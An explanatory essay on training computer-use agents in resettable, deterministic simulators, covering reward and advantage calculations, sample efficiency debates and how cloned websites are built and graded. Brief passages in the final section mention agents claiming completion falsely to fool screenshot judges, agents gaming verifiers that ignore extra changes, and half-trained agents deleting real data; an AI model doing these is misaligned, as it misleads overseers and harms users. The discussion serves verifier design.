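# Deterministic simulators for training computer-use agents, and the limits of simulation for other skills

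## The argument for simulators and the background it needs

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software by reading the screen or page, then clicking and typing. Developers train such agents partly by letting them practise, often in a simulator. A simulator is a program that stands in for the real setting, taking the agent's actions and returning their results. Simulators have made practice cheap for many software tasks, but people disagree about whether something similar could work for skills such as running a company or winning an election. Comparing two tasks shows where the difficulty lies.

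An agent learning to order a particular item from an online shop needs a catalogue, a basket, a checkout page, a way to find out whether it bought the right thing, and a way to start again. On a live site, every attempt costs money and leaves an order behind, and the shop may object. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. A clone, meaning a simulator that imitates a particular application or website, avoids these problems. The developer can reset it to an exact earlier state after each attempt and run many copies side by side. The attempts can also be very short. Models trained in *WebShop* (2022), an early simulated shop, later took under 8 seconds per attempt on the real Amazon site, where people took 815 seconds on average.

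Suppose the task is to win a seat in the United States Senate. The agent would need voters, donors, staff, journalists and an opponent, all of whom react to what it does. When Lyndon Johnson won a Texas seat in 1948, the voting alone ran from a first primary on July 24, through a run-off in August, to the general election on November 2. A given seat normally comes up once every six years, and the country filled only 35 in November 2026, each with its own candidates and electorate. Election officials publish a count, so anyone can check who won, but nobody can rerun the 1948 race from July with a different speech.

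The two tasks differ in horizon, which is the number of decisions or length of time between starting a task and learning its outcome. They differ even more in how often anyone can repeat them.

### How an agent practises

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) describes computer use as a loop in which the agent perceives the state of the computer, selects an action and observes the effect. Some agents type commands and get text back, but the ones discussed here use the interface a person would see. In *CUA-Gym* (2026), a project that builds training environments for these agents, the model receives a raw screenshot and responds with actions such as typing, pressing a key, scrolling or waiting. It may send several actions in a row before it receives another screenshot. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because they treat it as a rule that picks an action based on what it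 observes. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the starting state to the end.

*cua-speedrun* (2026) defines a practice task by four parts: an interactive environment, an initial state, an instruction in ordinary language and a verifier, which is a function that checks the result. The agent acts until it stops or reaches a limit. This produces a trajectory τ (the record of what the agent saw and did) and a final state *s*, which the verifier *V* turns into a score, *r* = *V*(τ, *s*). In the shop, the initial state might be an empty basket, the instruction "order the blue kettle", and the verifier a short program that looks for the right order in the shop's database. Because the score can also depend on the trajectory, the program could mark down an agent that bought three wrong kettles and cancelled them before ordering the right one.

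The score serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This requires a verifier that fits the starting state. *UI-Mate* (2026) gives the minimum requirement as two equations: the verifier must return 0 on the untouched initial state and 1 on a reference state in which the task is complete. A verifier that accepted any new order would satisfy both equations but would also reward an order for the wrong item. *UI-Mate* therefore adds a separate stage that tests whether each verifier correctly checks the task in the instruction.

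Even a careful verifier can miss part of what a buyer wants. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that purchasing and scheduling involve correct procedure and often personal preferences, which a changed web address or a submitted form does not fully capture. Software tasks, too, therefore vary in how fully they can be checked.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, is training on rollouts whose success a program can check. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which applied the method to mathematics problems and to instructions with checkable requirements. Earlier practice had often relied on a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* put a verification function in its place. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, training there maximises the average value of

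*v*(*x*, *y*) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where *v* is the verifier's score. The second term is a penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy π has moved from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this stage, and β sets how heavily that movement counts. The penalty discourages the policy from wrecking its other abilities in pursuit of reward. For a computer-use agent, the "answer" is a whole rollout of clicks and keystrokes. By the end of 2025 RLVR had become the main new stage in the training of language models, in the judgement of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose review of the year Willison (2025) quotes.

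The amount of practice needed depends on the learner's sample efficiency. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel treats this as the amount of data a learner must see in a domain before it can work there fluently. The less data it needs, the higher its sample efficiency. Current models have low sample efficiency during training. Patel estimates that they are trained on close to a million times as many words as a person encounters while growing up.

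### Patel's argument

That deficit is the starting point of a second essay from the same month. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, asks why computer use had improved so much more slowly than coding and mathematics, although its results are just as easy to check. The answer Patel favours grows into an argument about AI progress in general. Broken into premises, it runs like this:

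1. AI models learn inefficiently. In training they need far more experience than a person does to reach the same skill.
2. Cheap repetition can make up for this. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of later sessions, so even very wasteful practice can be worth buying.
3. Repetition on this scale needs a replayable simulator as well as a checkable result.
4. Developers can clone software. They can build copies of Slack, Gmail and other common applications, although Patel found the work too labour-intensive in mid-2026 and expected better coding models to take it over.
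5. Nobody can clone a business, a court case, a financial market or an election in the same way. The attempt involves the outside world, and its outcome may take months or years to arrive. Nobody can rerun it thousands of times with small changes to find out which action made the difference.

Patel concludes that models will have to learn skills of this last kind from scarce, ambiguous real experience, which will require much better sample efficiency.

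Patel calls a domain that suits mass practice "grindable"; "farmable" means the same. In the essay's coding example, a developer makes a thousand identical copies of a software project with a missing feature and sets an agent to work on each. The simulator should also be deterministic, so that the same actions from the same state always give the same result. Then, if one rollout succeeds and another fails, the difference must come from the agent's actions. The argument probably doesn't need strict determinism, because a developer can average out some randomness by running more attempts, as people do when they train backgammon programs. A Senate race also involves luck, but it can't be rerun to average that luck out.

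Two parts of this argument are doubtful. The first is the evidence for the claim that a checkable result is not enough. Patel infers this largely from the slow progress of computer use, but the essay lists other possible causes. Models see much less good visual material than text in their early training. Video also fills up the context window, the limited amount of material a model can take in at once. An hour of video uses about as much room as a million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Any of these could explain some of the slow progress, and the essay offers no way to separate the causes.

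The other is a gap between the premises and the conclusion. Even if nobody can simulate an election, a model might become good at elections through practice on other things, much as a person who has managed large projects brings useful experience to a first campaign. Researchers call this transfer, meaning improvement on tasks or settings that were not part of training. The AI companies are betting on it, and Patel calls the outcome an open empirical question. The argument needs a sixth premise, that transfer from simulators will fall well short. The essay gives reasons to suspect this without claiming to have shown it.

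A month earlier, Tom Reed (2026) had made a similar case in *The Goodhart Singularity*. Reed argues that models become good at what they can practise, and that AI companies lack the data to let them practise most things. Both Reed and Patel want models to learn from deployment, but they disagree about how much better sample efficiency would help. Patel thinks it would make the small supply of experience useful. Reed argues that it cannot help where the relevant data do not exist, which is often the case because the data are created only when customers or voters respond to something real. Reed credits Patel's earlier writing as one source of the idea, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

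### Karpathy's three conditions

Part of this was already in circulation. In November 2025 Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, argued that older software automates whatever people can specify, while trained neural networks automate whatever people can verify. What matters is how far an AI can "practice" a task, and Karpathy gave three conditions for the environment:

- resettable: the learner can start a new attempt;
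- efficient: it can make a great many attempts;
- rewardable: some automated process can score each one.

A cloned shop satisfies all of these conditions. The live Amazon site is rewardable, at least roughly, but purchases there don't reset automatically and the site's owner limits the number of attempts. The Senate race is rewardable in the narrow sense that votes are counted, but it fails the other conditions completely.

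Patel's complaint that verifiability is not enough differs from Karpathy's view mostly in vocabulary. Karpathy calls a task "verifiable" if it meets all three conditions, whereas Patel uses the word only for the scoring and "grindable" for the rest. Karpathy's 2026 summary of a talk at Sequoia, the venture capital firm, lists the conditions as "resettable, repeatable, and rewardable", which is even closer to Patel's version. Patel adds that models need so many resets because they learn so inefficiently, and he predicts that whole areas of human skill will stay out of reach of this kind of training. Karpathy left that question more open, saying that abilities outside the verifiable area would have to come from generalization, with "fingers crossed", or from weaker methods such as imitating people.

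### Which premises can be tested

Experiments could contradict most of the argument's claims. To test whether models learn inefficiently, researchers can give a model and a person the same unfamiliar task and count the attempts each needs. To test whether repetition makes up for this inefficiency, they can add rollouts and measure whether skill keeps rising and how many rollouts each gain takes. The need for a replayable simulator is harder to isolate. A clean test would train two copies of one model on the same checkable tasks and allow resets for only one of them.

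Cloning can be tested by training an agent in the copy and then trying it on the original. *WebShop* did this in 2022 with 100 shopping instructions. On the real Amazon site, its best model, trained first on human examples and then by reinforcement learning, fully succeeded on 25% of the instructions, compared with 19% for a simple hand-written rule and 65% for people. Its average score, which gives credit for a partly correct purchase, was 65.9, compared with 45.8 for the rule. Some of what the model learned in the simulated shop therefore carried over to the real one. However, it fully succeeded on only six more instructions than the rule, and the models of 2022 were far weaker than today's.

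Patel's claim that developers "simply can't" build simulators of businesses and elections is different, because no number of failed attempts would prove it. It could be refuted by a single agent that practised in a simulated company and then, because of that practice, ran a real one better. The claim could also be partly true. A simulator might capture how a firm manages its stock but miss how its customers change their minds, and it would then be useful for part of the job.

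Patel's essay says computer use "may soon be solved" as coding models learn to build faithful clones, so it is a poor place to look for the argument's limits. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic had said much the same in an earlier interview with Patel, though he conceded that agents had lagged behind expectations. Results since then fit the forecast, but computer use is still well short of solved. The OSWorld 2.0 benchmark has 108 long desktop tasks, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours each. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement called the new model state of the art on computer use, and a leaderboard kept by the company Steel lists it at 72.6% on this benchmark. In late November the highest entry was 77.9%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Both scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks. Fable 5.1 fully completed 41.7% of the tasks in a run with modified tasks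 and grading, and the best full-completion rate outside that run was 32.0%. The older GPT-5.5 had fully completed 13.0% in a run by the benchmark's makers.

The cause of these gains matters more to Patel's argument than their size. If practice in clones produced them, they support the claim that easily repeated practice can substitute for efficient learning. If better vision or longer context windows caused most of the gains, the earlier slow progress in computer use was weak evidence that models need replayable simulators. Neither finding would settle whether anyone can build a useful simulator of a company or an election.

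## How repeated attempts become learning, and why so many are needed

In training, a model makes "hundreds to thousands of rollouts per task", by Patel's estimate, whereas a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice. The model needs this many partly because current methods train it by comparing its attempts with one another, and many of these comparisons provide little or no information.

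### One update, step by step

A widely used algorithm for this kind of training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which helped to produce the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The *CUA-Gym* researchers used a close relative, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which they considered more stable for their type of model. One update works like this:

1. The training program picks a task and puts the simulator into that task's starting state.
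2. The policy attempts the task *G* times from that state. In *CUA-Gym*, *G* is 16. The attempts differ because the model picks its actions partly at random.
3. The verifier gives each rollout a reward *r*ᵢ. In the simplest case this is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. The program works out each rollout's advantage, *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − μ)/σ, where μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation.
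5. The program changes the policy so that actions from rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely, and actions from rollouts with a negative advantage become less likely.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts to order the blue kettle succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The 16 advantages add up to zero. The update favours whatever the four successful attempts did differently, even though nobody has shown the model a correct order.

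The last step has a brake on it. GSPO maximises the group's average of

min(ρᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*ᵢ), with ρᵢ = (π_new(τᵢ)/π_old(τᵢ))^(1/|τᵢ|)

The ratio ρᵢ compares how likely the changed policy is to produce rollout τᵢ with how likely the old policy was, averaged over the rollout's length |τᵢ|. *CUA-Gym* set ε to 0.2, so a successful rollout stops changing the model once the ratio has risen by 20%. This limits how much one lucky batch can change the model. The researchers switched off the KL penalty, which would have kept the model close to its earlier version, because early tests showed no benefit from it.

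A full *CUA-Gym* run repeats the procedure for 128 tasks at each of 1,000 steps, producing about 2 million scored rollouts. The training set has 10,858 tasks, so each gets about 190 rollouts, near the bottom of Patel's range.

### Groups that teach nothing

If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The developer has then used compute on 16 rollouts without changing the policy.

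If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *G* attempts is mixed is 1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*. The table gives this chance for groups of 16, and its last column shows how much information a single pass or fail contains.

| Success rate | Chance of a mixed group | Information per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 1 bit |
| 5% | 56% | 0.29 bits |
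| 1% | 15% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.011 bits |

At a success rate of 0.1%, even 1,000 rollouts have only a 63% chance of including a success. More than a third of the time, the developer would run all 1,000 and learn nothing from them. The chance is the same whether the rollouts form one large group or many small ones.

Groups like this are common. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, gave a small language model eight attempts at each of 37,970 mathematics problems. On 51.4% of the problems, the model got either all eight right or all eight wrong. A developer who picked problems at random would have wasted about half of the attempts, at least at the start of training.

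Developers can reduce the waste by choosing tasks more carefully. Echoverse, a project that trains computer-use agents, keeps only tasks that the agent solves in one to three of four attempts. DAPO, another method, discards uniform groups and generates more until the batch is full. Koyluoglu's method predicts which problems will give mixed results before generating anything, and DAPO needed about twice as many rollouts to reach the same accuracy. But no selection method can help with a task that the model never solves. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls such problems the "dead zone". On its set of hard problems, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% when allowed 16 tries at each.

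There are two common ways out of the dead zone. One is to show the model some successes first. *CUA-Gym* began by training its model on 3,578 successful rollouts from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Patel says AI companies buy so many demonstrations from human experts because models need some starting chance of success.

The other is partial credit, which can give a group of attempts usefully different scores even if none of them finishes the task. For example, one *CUA-Gym* spreadsheet task asks for a formula that pads employee numbers to five digits. The verifier gives 0.4 for a correct formula in the first cell, up to 0.3 for the cells below it, and up to 0.3 for having each formula refer to the right row.

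Rare successes bring a different problem, because the update strongly reinforces a lone success even if it was a fluke or a mistake by the verifier. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that, with pass/fail rewards, the advantage of a success is the square root of the ratio of failures to successes. A lone success among 16 attempts therefore gets √15, or about 3.9, compared with 1 when half the group succeeds. *CUA-Gym* avoids some of this by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

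### How much a pass or fail can teach

The last column of the table comes from information theory. A result that has probability *p* of being a success contains, on average,

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

An attempt gives the most information, one bit, when the success rate *p* is 50%, because the result is then hardest to predict. At 0.1%, it takes almost 90 attempts to get one bit.

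In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information a model gets per token from reinforcement learning and from pre-training, the earlier stage in which it learns to predict the next token of an enormous body of text. He estimates that each token of pre-training text can give a model at most 16 bits of information, and about 3 bits for most of training. In reinforcement learning, a long reasoning problem might take over 10,000 tokens to produce one pass or fail, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a person an hour and a half, Ord guesses that a model generates about a million tokens per attempt, which would give it roughly a millionth as much information as pre-training does for the same amount of computing.

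By the same arithmetic, if *CUA-Gym*'s verifiers only passed or failed each rollout, the results of all 2 million rollouts would contain at most 2 million bits, or about 250 kilobytes. Partial credit raises this limit, though probably not by much.

These are upper limits, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. Some bits are also more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while much of the text in pre-training is of little use to anyone. A model that already knows two ways of filling in a form needs only one bit to learn which of them works. Ord's estimate therefore helps explain why a model learns so little from each result, but we can't use it to predict how many attempts a particular skill will take.

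A rollout also contains far more information than its reward, because the agent sees how the application responds to every click. But *CUA-Gym* doesn't train the model to predict those responses. The model uses the screenshots as input for choosing its next action, and only its own output receives a training signal. Much of what a person would learn from a failed attempt, such as where a menu leads, is lost unless it affects the reward.

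### What identical starts contribute

GRPO compares rollouts that began in the same state. To see why this matters, suppose that half of a task's possible starting states are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate. In the easy ones, say, the kettle is on the first page of results. The overall success rate is 50%, so the variance of the reward is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It splits into two parts:

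- variation between starts: (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16
- variation between attempts from the same start: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

If the attempts in a group begin from different starting states, 64% of the variance in reward comes from differences between those states. An agent that searched badly from an easy start will often look better than one that searched well from a hard start. Giving every attempt the same start removes that 64%. With mixed starts, a developer would need about 2.8 times as many attempts to estimate the average reward as precisely.

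The starting state has to include everything that could make one attempt easier than another. For training in an open-world game, *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026) fixes the task, the player's initial inventory, the interface settings and the seed, the number the game uses to generate its world.

Older methods can remove this variation without identical starts. They train a second network, called a critic, to estimate how likely success is from each state, and compare the result with that estimate. But the critic also has to learn from experience, and its errors affect the training. With a resettable simulator, the developer can instead measure the difficulty of a start by trying it 16 times.

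### Four properties that people run together

People often call a good simulator "deterministic" when they mean several properties at once, though a setting can have any of these without the others. Resetting makes fair comparisons possible, parallel copies save time, determinism removes luck from the environment, and exact grading ensures that the reward reflects the task.

| Setting | Reset | Parallel copies | Determinism | Exact grading |
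|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned shop | Yes | Yes | Mostly | If the verifier is sound |
| Backgammon program | Yes | Yes | No, because of the dice | Yes |
| Robot arm moved back to its start | Roughly | Few and expensive | No | Depends on the task |
| Live online shop | No | Limited | No | Partly |
| Senate race | No | No | No | Yes |

Running many copies in parallel makes it practical to collect millions of attempts, each of which provides little information. *CUA-Gym* used 2,000 virtual machines, which are simulated computers, and kept them busy more than 75% of the time during a run of about five days. A single machine would have needed about 20 years to do the same work.

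Determinism is the least necessary of the four, since a developer can average out luck by running more attempts, as with backgammon. Suppose one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 60%, and each action's results vary only because of luck in the environment. It takes about 200 attempts with each action before the difference is twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from noise.

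A developer can often avoid this problem without removing the randomness, by making it repeatable. *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao et al., 2018) tested this with an agent that sends incoming jobs to one of two servers. The best rule is to choose the shorter queue, but a standard algorithm struggled to learn it because a burst of large jobs could make a good choice look bad. The researchers then replayed the same random sequence of arrivals and judged each choice against the usual result for that sequence. The variance of the updates fell by a factor of 50, and the agent's reward in testing was 33% higher.

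*PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013) shows that this idea applies to any random decision problem that has a suitable simulator. Normally the simulator draws a random number whenever it needs one. In PEGASUS, the developer draws all the numbers in advance and gives them to the simulator as a list. This makes the simulator deterministic for the developer, because the next state is now a fixed function *g*(*s*, *a*, *p*) of the current state *s*, the action *a* and the next number *p* on the list. The agent never sees the list, so the problem is as uncertain for it as before.

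To compare policies, the developer draws *m* such lists, called scenarios, and averages each policy's results over all of them, so every policy faces the same luck. In one test, Ng and Jordan used 30 scenarios to train a policy to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal one kilometre away. The median distances ridden by ten trained policies ranged from about 1 to 1.07 kilometres. Earlier policies for the same simulator rode about 7 kilometres to reach the goal.

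Reusing the same random outcomes can also make a worthless policy look good. Ng and Jordan construct a problem with infinitely many actions, each with an even chance of winning or losing. For any finite set of scenarios, some action wins in all of them by chance, so a search for the best policy can pick it even though it is no better than the others. The same could happen to an agent that practises for too long on a few fixed seeds. The remedy is to keep the seed fixed within a comparison and change it between comparisons.

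Repeatable luck can therefore replace determinism in Patel's argument, but businesses and elections still pose a problem. The method of Mao and colleagues replays recorded events, which must not depend on what the agent does. Job arrivals can satisfy that condition, but customers and voters respond to the agent. PEGASUS allows for responses, but only if somebody can write the function *g* that produces them.

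### Assigning credit to single steps

Even with identical starts and no luck involved, comparing a group of rollouts shows which ones went well but not which actions made the difference. *CUA-Gym* allows up to 100 turns per rollout and applies the reward for the whole attempt to all of them. A pointless detour in a successful attempt therefore gets the same credit as the decisive click. The detour should lose that credit over many rollouts because it also appears in failures, so training needs more attempts.

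Saved states allow a more direct test. *Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) first runs one attempt from start to finish. It then restores the simulator to the points where the model was least certain what to do and tries several alternatives from each. Each alternative runs to the end of the task, and its advantage is its reward compared with the average of the others. The alternatives share everything before the branch, so earlier steps can't affect the comparison. This is the earlier calculation about starting states, applied to the middle of a task. If earlier steps explain much of the variation in reward, branching removes a lot of noise.

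With the same number of scored results, branching raised success by 3.6 to 6.1 percentage points over GRPO and a similar method. The tests covered *WebShop*, a simulated household and a set of software repairs. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) likewise restores a software project to an earlier state and runs alternative actions to score particular decisions. *VinePPO* (2024) had already applied the idea to language models, and noted that few reinforcement learning settings allow resets in the middle of a task. Text generation does allow them, because a program can return to any half-finished answer.

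Testing every step like this would take far too much computation. *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) found that estimates for individual steps were consistently more accurate than GRPO's single score only with at least 512 samples, which required up to 1,000 times as much computation for sampling. He et al. limit the computation by branching at only a few points. Their gains suggest that a rough comparison at a well-chosen step can help even if it poorly estimates that step's exact value.

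Saved states also help with tasks that the agent almost never completes. If a task has 20 decisions and the agent gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the whole task about 1% of the time, so a group of 16 attempts has only a 17% chance of containing a success. If the agent instead starts from a saved state with five decisions left, it succeeds 33% of the time, and nearly every group contains both successes and failures.

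Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026) train agents in roughly this way in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*. They save states along a successful attempt by a stronger model and start practice near the end. When the agent succeeds more than 75% of the time, they move the starting point earlier. The full method, which adds practice on single uncertain steps, needed 56 to 61% fewer interactions with the simulator than plain GRPO and produced better agents. However, it requires an existing successful attempt at each task, which for the *CUA-Gym* clones came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

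The experiment also supports saving states instead of replaying the actions that led to them. In the *CUA-Gym* clones, restoring a state took 3.2 seconds, while replaying ten actions took 11.3 seconds. Replaying can also lead to a different state, because pages load at slightly different speeds and animations change the timing. Even cloned software is not always perfectly deterministic, but a good snapshot greatly reduces this problem.

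### How large is the gap with people?

Grouped rollouts explain how current training uses so many attempts, but they don't show that a better learner could manage with far fewer. Patel's evidence for that claim comes mainly from how people learn.

Patel's million-fold figure rests on two estimates. Someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood, while leading models train on "10s to 100s of trillions" of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human figure and 200 trillion is a million times, so Patel's figure is near the top of a wide range. It also measures reading rather than practice, so it is no basis for estimating how many rollouts a new skill should need.

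Patel answers three common objections to the comparison.

Evolution may also have trained people on the vast experience of their ancestors, but Patel argues that the human genome is far too small to store anything like the parameters of a leading model. Patel puts the genome at about 3 gigabytes, while the parameters take up terabytes. The genome is actually about 0.75 gigabytes, because it has 3 billion base pairs at two bits each. Patel suggests that evolution found good settings and goals for learning, and that most of the learning itself happens within a lifetime. A genome this small can't hold a copy of everything people know, but it could still give children a very useful head start.

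Children take in sights, sounds and touch as well as words. Patel estimates the total at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, but points out that blind and deaf people are just as intelligent without much of this input. The essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* likewise notes that their fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, is often normal.

**Size.** Larger models need less data, and the brain may be larger than any model. Patel's reply uses a formula from the 2022 Chinchilla study of language models, in which the prediction error is

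*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. The terms for size and data are separate, so even an infinitely large model would remove only the size term. Such a model could reach the same error as one that divides its computing budget optimally between size and data, while using less data by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β). With the study's exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this factor is about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. If the formula holds at such extremes, which nobody has tested, size can't account for a gap of thousands or more.

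Samuel Knoche takes the opposite view in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, and argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent nearly two decades learning about objects, motion and other people. Knoche cites a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who altered a simple video game so that ladders, monsters and other objects no longer looked like what they were. People took over 20 minutes to finish the altered game instead of under two, largely because they could no longer use what they already knew about such objects.

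Knoche also estimates that a child's eyes send the brain about 15 times as much information by age 12 as a leading model gets from text. Evidence from blind people, which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised in reply, weakens this point considerably. Byrnes added that a teenage driver's life experience doesn't settle the matter either, because no existing algorithm could spend 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours. Knoche sees about a 60% chance that a much larger version of a current system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That would be a large improvement, but still much more practice than a teenager gets.

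Knoche's most useful argument here is about the information that GRPO and GSPO leave unused. Some systems learn a model of how their environment responds and then practise inside it. One of them, EfficientZero V2, beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each, but it did very badly on several games that required long exploration. Byrnes objects that imagined practice is still practice. That is a fair point about how brains compare with machines, but it matters less to a developer with few real attempts but plenty of computing power.

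Neither side has measured how many attempts an already educated model needs to learn one more skill, compared with an educated person, though this is the comparison most relevant to simulators. Patel notes that a programmer doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new language, while models seem to need a great deal of data for each new skill. This observation is plausible, but it isn't an experimental result. It also applies to training rather than to learning within a session, where models can pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example. Knoche's argument shows that the million-fold figure is a poor guide to this comparison, but not that the remaining gap is small.

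For many software skills, the number of attempts may not matter to a developer because, as Patel argues, the cost of training is spread over so many later sessions. The larger *CUA-Gym* run used 61,440 hours of processor time on specialised chips. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is about $184,000, or roughly a fiftieth of a cent per session over a billion sessions. This leaves out the cost of the original model and of building the simulators, but even a total a hundred times larger would be only about two cents per session. Knoche similarly concludes that models could remain 100 times less efficient than people and still automate many jobs.

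The calculation assumes that the developer can get as many attempts as the training needs, and that the skill will be useful in a great many sessions. Both are true of filling in forms in common applications, but neither is true of planning a campaign strategy for one state in one year.

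## How a software simulator works and how it is built

To train an agent through large-scale practice, a developer needs somewhere to run millions of attempts, and a live application is rarely suitable. *Echoverse*, a Microsoft Research project by Pandya, Gupta and colleagues that builds clones for training agents, lists five things that reinforcement learning needs from its environment, none of which the live web provides.

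Bookings on other live sites, like purchases on Amazon, don't reset after each attempt, and the owners often slow down or block automated visitors. The sites also keep changing. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* points out that a redesign can turn a correct sequence of clicks into a misleading example overnight.

Blocking affects even a short test. On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on public websites, Pandya and colleagues found that one small model succeeded 66.5% of the time through a browser service that gets past such blocks, but 50.9% of the time when it connected directly from a data centre.

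Outsiders can't see the records behind a live site, so a second model usually has to judge from screenshots whether the agent succeeded. Such judges tend to mark a task as complete when the agent claims to have finished, even if its last action never went through. A half-trained agent on a live site may also delete real data or buy a $5,000 item. Much of the most useful work happens behind a login, in email, banking or health records, where a developer can't let an agent experiment on other people's accounts.

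Developers can avoid some of these problems by recording the live web. *MintAct* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), an Apple project, uses a system called Weblica that saves all the traffic of a real browsing session and plays it back offline. Weblica first strips out details that change on every visit, such as timestamps. But a recording contains only the pages that somebody visited, so developers still need a working application to process a new booking.

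### One booking, from start to reset

A good example comes from Garg, Caples and colleagues, in *REAL*, a set of cloned websites published in 2025. The user asks the agent to book the last place they stayed in London with a rating of at least 4.5 stars, for 12 to 14 December. The agent must also message the landlord and mention the earlier stay. Suppose this task took place in EchoStay, the Echoverse project's clone of a lodging marketplace. One attempt would run like this:

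1. The developers have already filled a database with the contents of the site. EchoStay's has 23 tables and about 180,000 rows, including 3,700 listings and 5,400 bookings. The listings come from a public dataset of real short-term rentals. For this task, the user's earlier London stay must be among the bookings.
2. The application starts on a fixed date. With a real clock, 12 December would sooner or later be in the past.
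3. The training program makes a private copy of the database for this attempt.
4. The agent looks through the user's past stays, opens the right listing, chooses the dates and number of guests, pays, and writes to the landlord. Each click sends a request to the application's own code, which updates the copy and returns a new page.
5. When the agent stops, the program lists every difference between the original database and the copy. A successful attempt adds a booking and a message.
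6. The verifier compares these differences with the expected ones and gives a reward.
7. The program throws the copy away, and the next attempt starts from a fresh one.

Pandya and colleagues define such an environment as

*E* = (*S*, *A*, *T*, *O*, *D*₀)

*S* is the set of possible states, and *A* is the set of actions available in the browser. The transition function *T* is the application's code, which determines the new state after each action. *O* turns a state into what the agent sees, and *D*₀ is the initial database.

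A simulator's state is defined as the content of its database, not the picture on the screen. This makes an exact reset as easy as copying a file, and it lets the verifier check what actually happened. For example, a booking page might show "Thank you!" even though the application saved nothing, but the verifier would find no booking in the database. The definition leaves out anything that exists only in the browser, such as a half-completed form, so each attempt also needs a fresh browser session.

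Garg and colleagues keep each cloned site's records in browser storage that survives page reloads, so the clones need no separate database. A researcher can reset a clone by visiting an address that ends in "/clear". Another address shows everything that has changed since the start.

### Grading answers and changes

Some tasks ask the agent to find something out, while others ask it to change something. Pandya and colleagues grade them separately:

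- For a read task, the verifier compares the agent's answer with one that the developers' system took from the database when it created the task.
- For a write task, the verifier looks for the required change among the differences between the two databases. Anything that was already there doesn't count.
- For a task with both parts, the score is the lower of the two, so a correct booking can't make up for a wrong answer about its price.

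Of the 353 tasks in the project's reinforcement learning set, 180 were of the combined kind.

A language model makes the final comparison, because an exact match would be too strict. If the database holds a price of $287.62, an answer of "$288" should pass. This is much easier than judging an agent on a live site, since the model only compares the expected result with the actual one. It doesn't receive the agent's account of what it did, so the agent can't earn a reward by giving a persuasive but false account.

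The judge ignores any changes beyond the required ones. This is sensible if the agent stars an email while marking it as read, but it could also pass an agent that makes the right booking and cancels another. *CUA-Gym* has a related weakness. Its verifiers check only the final state, so they can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive series of steps that ends in the same state. A stricter verifier could require that nothing else changed, but it would reject many harmless attempts.

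### Making attempts repeatable

To make a clone deterministic, the developer has to control the clock, the data, the random seeds and the network, as well as give the clone a private copy of the database.

Garg and colleagues lock the date pickers and time zones, and fix every price, message and availability status. Random seeds are easier to overlook. Developers often fill a clone with names and prices from a random number generator. A reset may run the generator again, and a different seed would then produce different data.

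Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, found this fault in their own system, VeriEnv. In one task, the agent must find the cheapest apartment in Columbus, Ohio, and the stored answer is "Reed-Hill Apartments". If a reset changes the prices, another building may become the cheapest, and the verifier will mark the right answer wrong. Lost seeds were the most common cause of incorrect verdicts. The remedy is to rerun the program that produced the stored answer and check whether the result is the same.

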